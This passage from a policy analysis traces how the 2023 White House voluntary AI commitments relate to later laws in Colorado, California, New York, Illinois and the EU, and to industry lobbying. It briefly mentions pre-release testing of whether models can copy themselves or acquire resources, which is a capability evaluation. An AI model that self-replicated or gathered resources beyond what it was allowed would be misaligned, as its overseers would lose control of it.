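An easier option is official guidance, like the guidance the government issued in 2014 to reassure companies that shared information about cyberattacks. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, and Congress added a statutory exemption for sharing cyberattack information in 2015. Woodward's department was considering guidance on AI safety in September 2026, but is not known to have issued any. Neither chamber is known to have passed the bill, which would permit the companies to warn each other but not require them to.

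### Why bias became the user's problem

The main promise in pledge 7 is to fund research on societal risks. Biden's reporting duty, the state laws on frontier AI and the EU's duties for the most capable models don't require companies to do this. Biden's reporting duty and the state laws also left out bias, and the EU's duties cover it only when the harm is large-scale.

Most bias rules instead apply when someone uses AI to make a decision. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an annual bias audit and publish a summary. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination.

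This division has a decent rationale. A general model may draft poems for one customer and rank job applicants for another, and its developer can't easily test it for every use. An employer using the model knows which jobs are open, who applied and who was hired, but may have no way to find out why the model prefers some applicants. A thousand employers could each have to discover a flaw that the developer could have found once. Pledges 1 and 6 would have put some of the work of finding such flaws on the developer.

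Colorado tried to give duties to both. Its 2024 AI Act covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education and health care. The 2026 replacement, SB 26-189, removes most of what resembled the pledges, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* set out:

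| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |
| Systems covered | Those that are a "substantial factor" in important decisions | Those that "materially influence" important decisions |
| Reasonable care to avoid discrimination | Required of developers and users | Not required |
| Yearly impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Notices and records | Required | Required |

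Under the 2024 act, a landlord who used software to rank prospective tenants would have had to assess each year whether it discriminated, and the software's developer would also have owed a duty of care. From January 2027, the law will mainly require disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Ordinary discrimination law will still apply to the landlord, but a rejected applicant may struggle to prove a case if nobody has tested the software.

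Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, expressed "reservations" when he signed the 2024 act, and legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). They postponed its start from February to June 2026. Businesses complained about its breadth, its cost and the uncertainty over how to comply. According to Enterprise DNA, a training company, xAI then challenged the act in court, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a judge suspended enforcement on 27 April. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

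The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. Companies that build systems for these uses must check their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and some users, such as banks that score borrowers, must assess the effects on people's rights. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In early December 2026 the duties were still in the law but did not yet apply.

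Pledge 7 also mentioned privacy and children. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already bound many of the signatories in 2023. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to take precautions with users they know to be minors, such as reminding them to take breaks. This is a duty to act, but it covers only one kind of product.

### AI for society's greatest challenges

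A legal duty based on pledge 8 would have to specify how much research a company owes, on which problem and by when. If a company spent $10 million on early cancer detection and found nothing useful, a regulator would have to decide whether it had complied. A company that makes chips or labels data might have no suitable researchers. Governments that want more cancer research normally pay for it with taxes instead of ordering companies to do it.

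They have mostly done the same with AI. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI contributed to it voluntarily. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research.

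California's SB 53 covers both subjects. It places safety duties on developers, but it directs a state consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that benefits the public. The consortium's work depends on funding from the legislature.

The training part of pledge 8 has one partial counterpart in law. From February 2025, the EU's AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure their staff understood AI well enough. This duty covered only a company's own staff, while pledge 8 was about students, workers in general and the public. Later that year, the European Commission proposed replacing the duty on companies with encouragement from governments.

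### Three possible explanations

The vague wording of the pledges explains some of these outcomes. Nobody can enforce a promise to "support" research or "commit generally" to protecting children without first rewriting it. But lawmakers did rewrite other vague promises. Pledge 2 only committed companies to "work toward" sharing information with governments, and New York turned that into a 72-hour deadline. Pledge 4 described a familiar kind of program that a law could have copied, but no legislature did.

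Lawmakers may have dropped pledge 8 because it would cost companies money without making anyone more secure, since research on climate change does not prevent cyberattacks. This explanation fits pledge 4 badly, because bounties cost a large company little and are meant to find dangerous flaws. Warnings between companies would also improve security, but the company that gives the warning takes a risk, mostly legal and commercial, while its competitor gets much of the benefit.

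Political opposition to rules on bias clearly mattered in Colorado, where the federal government joined a lawsuit against the act. But Governor Polis had doubts about the act while Biden was still president, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support for the replacement. The EU postponed its duties largely because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Opposition also can't explain why Illinois regulates bias in hiring but not in its law on frontier models. Lawmakers there seem to have accepted that bias needed rules and placed the duty on employers, who were already responsible for discrimination at work.

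## Did the promises cause the laws that resemble them?

The promises probably contributed only a little to the laws that resemble them. Some wording from the 2023 pledges reached the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 through other documents, and SB 53's author argued that it made existing promises binding. But when the companies made their pledges, the European Parliament had already voted for duties on powerful models, and the White House was drafting Executive Order 14110. The people who wrote SB 53 mostly credited other sources.

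### Why resemblance is weak evidence

Suppose a company already hires outside experts to red-team its models. In 2023 the White House asks it to pledge to do so, and it agrees. Two years later a legislator looks at what careful developers do and requires every large developer to do the same. The law will resemble the pledge even if the legislator has never read the pledge.

Much of pledge 1 described existing practice. In March 2023, four months before the pledges, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4. More than 50 outside experts had helped test the model, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had checked whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. The system card also discussed the model's biases and limitations, which pledge 6 later covered.

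A pledge and a law can also resemble each other because both draw on the same earlier idea. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed making people disclose the deepfakes they publish, and China has required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023. Lawmakers in California and the EU could easily have written their marking rules without pledge 5.

The Biden administration wrote both Executive Order 14110 and the pledges. In the July 2023 fact sheet that announced the pledges, the White House wrote that it was "currently developing an executive order". The two texts would probably have looked alike even if the companies had refused to sign.

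It is harder to rule out an indirect effect, in which the pledges changed what companies did and lawmakers then copied the companies. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023, so their study can't show whether this happened.

### Which came first?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes GPT-4's system card |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament votes for duties on foundation models |
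| 21 July 2023 | The first seven companies make the pledges |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy; State Senator Scott Wiener outlines a Californian bill on advanced AI |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110; the G7 publishes its code |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on stricter duties for models with systemic risk |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |
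| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 942, on marking content, and vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | Newsom's expert group publishes its report; New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

The European Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, five weeks before the pledges. Its text would have required developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt for many tasks) to find and reduce foreseeable risks. Parliament also suggested involving independent experts in testing. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used for training. So the EU can't have got the idea of regulating these models from the pledges.

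However, the Parliament's text treated all foundation models alike. The negotiations that ended in December 2023 added the separate class for models with systemic risk, with its duties to test adversarially and report incidents. By then the negotiators could read the pledges, Biden's order and the G7 code, so the timing allows for some American influence on the part of the Act that most resembles pledge 1.

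Newsom signed SB 53 twenty-six months after the first pledges. In between, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, OpenAI published a safety framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, the month of the Seoul commitments. Any of these could have given Wiener the idea of requiring a published safety plan. The 2023 pledges are a less likely source because no company promised in them to follow such a plan.

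### What the drafters credited

California left the best records. The main legislative analysis of its bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), names three inspirations: SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the report of an expert group that Newsom set up after he vetoed SB 1047. The analysis discusses the bill at length but doesn't mention the White House pledges.

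The expert group's report clearly influenced SB 53. After it came out in June 2025, Wiener's office changed the bill to "more closely align" with the recommendations, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The legislature cites the group twice in the enacted text's findings (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It also credits the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry practice, but again does not mention the White House.

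*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions the pledges briefly. It says that commitments secured by the Biden administration and the G7 call for public transparency reports, and that the Seoul commitments reinforce this. It argues that existing approaches leave out crucial elements of transparency. On a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about measures against them.

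Those scores suggest that the pledges may have helped SB 53 by falling short. Several of the scored developers had promised public reports in pledge 6, but a year later the industry was still disclosing too little. Legislators who saw this had a better argument for making reporting compulsory. The SB 53 findings contain much the same argument, though about safety frameworks.

Bommasani and colleagues also drew on evidence unrelated to AI companies' promises. They compared AI with tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet, and concluded from the first two that governments shouldn't rely on an industry's own account of its risks. The Assembly committee used their tobacco comparison to explain why developers should publish reports.

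Supporters of SB 53 were more willing to mention the promises. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies wrote that requiring safety protocols was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made", in a letter reproduced in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). But they traced particular provisions to the expert report and a transparency index from Stanford.

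The closest thing to a direct acknowledgment is a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. It says that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and establish safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". All four companies had signed both the White House and the Seoul texts. The commitment to test models could come from either text, but the commitment to establish safety protocols matches the Seoul text much better.

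Wiener also had a reason to describe the bill this way. He was waiting for the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill, and a law that only made companies keep their word would have sounded safer to sign. The release is therefore better evidence of how he promoted SB 53 than of how he wrote it.

New York and Illinois add little independent evidence because both states took much of their final text from California's SB 53. Any influence the pledges had on those passages came through California.

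The G7 had a closer connection to the pledges. The White House said in July 2023 that it wanted them to support the G7's work on AI and that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. The G7 published such a code three months later. The code repeats some of the pledges' sentences almost word for word, but it credits the OECD's AI principles instead. A drafting record can therefore omit a source that the drafters used.

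### A test of distinctive wording

If a law and the commitments share an ordinary phrase such as "publish a report", that is weak evidence that the law drew on the commitments. A shared unusual phrase is stronger evidence, provided that nobody was using it before July 2023.

| Wording or idea | Did it exist before the pledges? | Where it appeared later | Did lawmakers borrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
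| Testing whether a model can copy itself | Yes, in GPT-4's system card | Executive Order 14110, G7 code, preamble to the EU's AI Act | The EU almost certainly borrowed the phrasing, through the G7 |
| "Unreleased model weights" | The concern did; no earlier policy text with the phrase is known | G7 code, Seoul commitments, California report, SB 53 | Probably, through the California report |
| A tool to detect a company's own content | Yes, as a product | SB 942 | Possibly |

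GPT-4 had already been tested for self-replication, as its system card shows, but the White House worded the risk in a particular way, as the capacity of models "to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". The preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'", then adds a risk that was not in the pledge, models that train other models. The G7 code adds the same risk in the same place, so the EU's drafters almost certainly worked from that code, which had adapted the American text.

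The preamble's wording on weapons also supports this. The pledge warned that AI could lower barriers to entry for weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", and the preamble lists the same four activities in the same order. It attributes the list to "international approaches" without naming them.

This is the clearest case of borrowing, but its legal effect is modest. The borrowed wording is in the preamble, which helps officials and courts interpret the Act, while the duty to test is in Article 55. Without the pledges, the EU would probably still have required testing, perhaps with a differently worded list of dangers.

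The phrase about weights reached SB 53 less directly. The law requires a framework to cover how a developer protects "unreleased model weights" from "internal or external parties". The California report had called for openness about whether companies could secure "unreleased model weights" against theft from inside or outside, and the bill's sponsors wrote that its cybersecurity provision mirrored the report. The report cited the G7 code and the Seoul commitments, which both use the White House's phrase "proprietary and unreleased model weights".

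The wording of pledge 3 probably reached California law, but in three steps and without much of the pledge's content. The phrase has no special legal meaning, and California could have described the same files in other words.

It is harder to tell whether pledge 5 led to the detection tool requirement in SB 942. Some companies had offered such tools before the pledge. OpenAI released one for text from its GPT-2 model in 2019, and the voice company ElevenLabs launched one for its own audio in June 2023. But SB 942 shared three features with pledge 5: a tool for each provider's own content, access through an API, and protection of the user's identity. This overlap makes it likely that somebody involved in the bill knew the pledge, although these are also sensible choices for anyone designing such a tool.

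The laws left out some of the pledges' most distinctive wording. Neither the EU nor the three states limited their laws to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", the test in the July 2023 pledges. SB 53 instead uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* traces to Executive Order 14110. That number is easier to follow from one text to another than anything in the eight pledges.

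### Prototype or delay?

The people who arranged the pledges hoped they would lead to law. The White House described them in the text as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, called them "a springboard and catalyst for doing more", according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. A year later, several people told Transformer that the pledges let policymakers see "prototypes of potential policies in action". Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, said they had been a foundation for work with governments around the world.

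The G7 code supports Kellogg's claim, and the state laws support it a little. A good prototype should also show lawmakers what works, but the pledges included no way to find that out. The White House didn't collect compliance reports that a legislature could have used to compare, say, two kinds of bug bounty. Lawmakers learned more from the safety frameworks that companies wrote later.

Skeptics feared the pledges would reduce the pressure on governments. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that companies had put together "the trappings" of responsible AI without much follow-through. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thought voluntary testing couldn't be enough forever and that assessments would eventually need "teeth".

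Voluntary codes gave governments and companies an argument against binding rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU deal with foundation models through codes of conduct, which could follow the G7's principles, instead of the duties the Parliament wanted. If the three countries had prevailed, the G7 principles, which descended from the White House pledges, would have helped keep Article 55 out of the AI Act. But the negotiators kept the binding duties and gave codes a supporting role.

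OpenAI tried something similar in California. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. Both are voluntary, so a company could have replaced a legal duty with a promise. SB 53 did not adopt this idea. It accepts federal standards only in place of its incident reporting rules.

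These attempts failed, and no legislature is known to have dropped a bill because of the 2023 pledges. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the closest case. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he cited safety guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and risk analyses by his own agencies, but not the companies' promises. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

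The argument that the commitments delayed legislation is more plausible for Congress, which has passed no law on frontier AI. But Congress also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and no White House pledges explain that failure. Attempts to block state AI laws have probably delayed binding rules more than the 2023 commitments have.

### What the companies lobbied for

A third view is that companies used the pledges to decide what later laws would cover. On the day of the announcement, Amba Kak, head of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to a "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors". She told the Associated Press that a wider public debate would raise issues on which companies would almost certainly make no voluntary commitments.

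The companies' lobbying shows what they were willing to accept as law. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all promised to test their models, opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener replied to OpenAI that the bill would require large developers to do what they had already committed to do.

He was right about testing, but the rest of SB 1047 went further than the companies' promises. It would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. At Seoul the companies had promised not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Under the bill, the state could have challenged a company's judgment in court. If a model caused deaths or certain other harms, the developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train it, and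 up to 30% for a repeat offense. A developer that had spent $1 billion on that computation would have risked a first penalty of $100 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Companies were friendlier to SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for requiring disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." The company told legislators that the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did, and would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. OpenAI and Meta mildly supported it but warned against a patchwork of state laws, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws could be unconstitutional if they excessively burdened trade between states.

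Trade groups lobbied harder. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, joined two other groups in opposing SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and considered a $1 million penalty excessive for a paperwork error. They also wanted the law to apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. That was reasonable, since a small company can build a dangerous model, but the change would also have put more duties on their members' smaller competitors.

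By then, legislators had already weakened SB 53 to answer its opponents. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they had:

- dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
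- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- let developers send summaries of internal risks to the state in confidence instead of publishing their assessments.

The fourth change probably explains why a developer doesn't have to report the theft of weights alone until somebody is hurt. The fifth means that outside red-teamers working under contract, whose help the companies promised to seek in pledge 1, have less protection than employees.

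In New York, the lobbying continued after the legislature passed the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul's changes brought the bill much closer to SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support. Others continued to oppose the bill. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

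This record supports Kak's broader worry about the industry's influence, but the companies exerted it mostly on the bills. The pledges did not set the limits of later laws. The states' frontier AI laws omit the bias testing that the companies had promised, and California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, though the companies had promised nothing about them. Legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 in September 2025 to satisfy its opponents, but Illinois made such audits compulsory ten months later.
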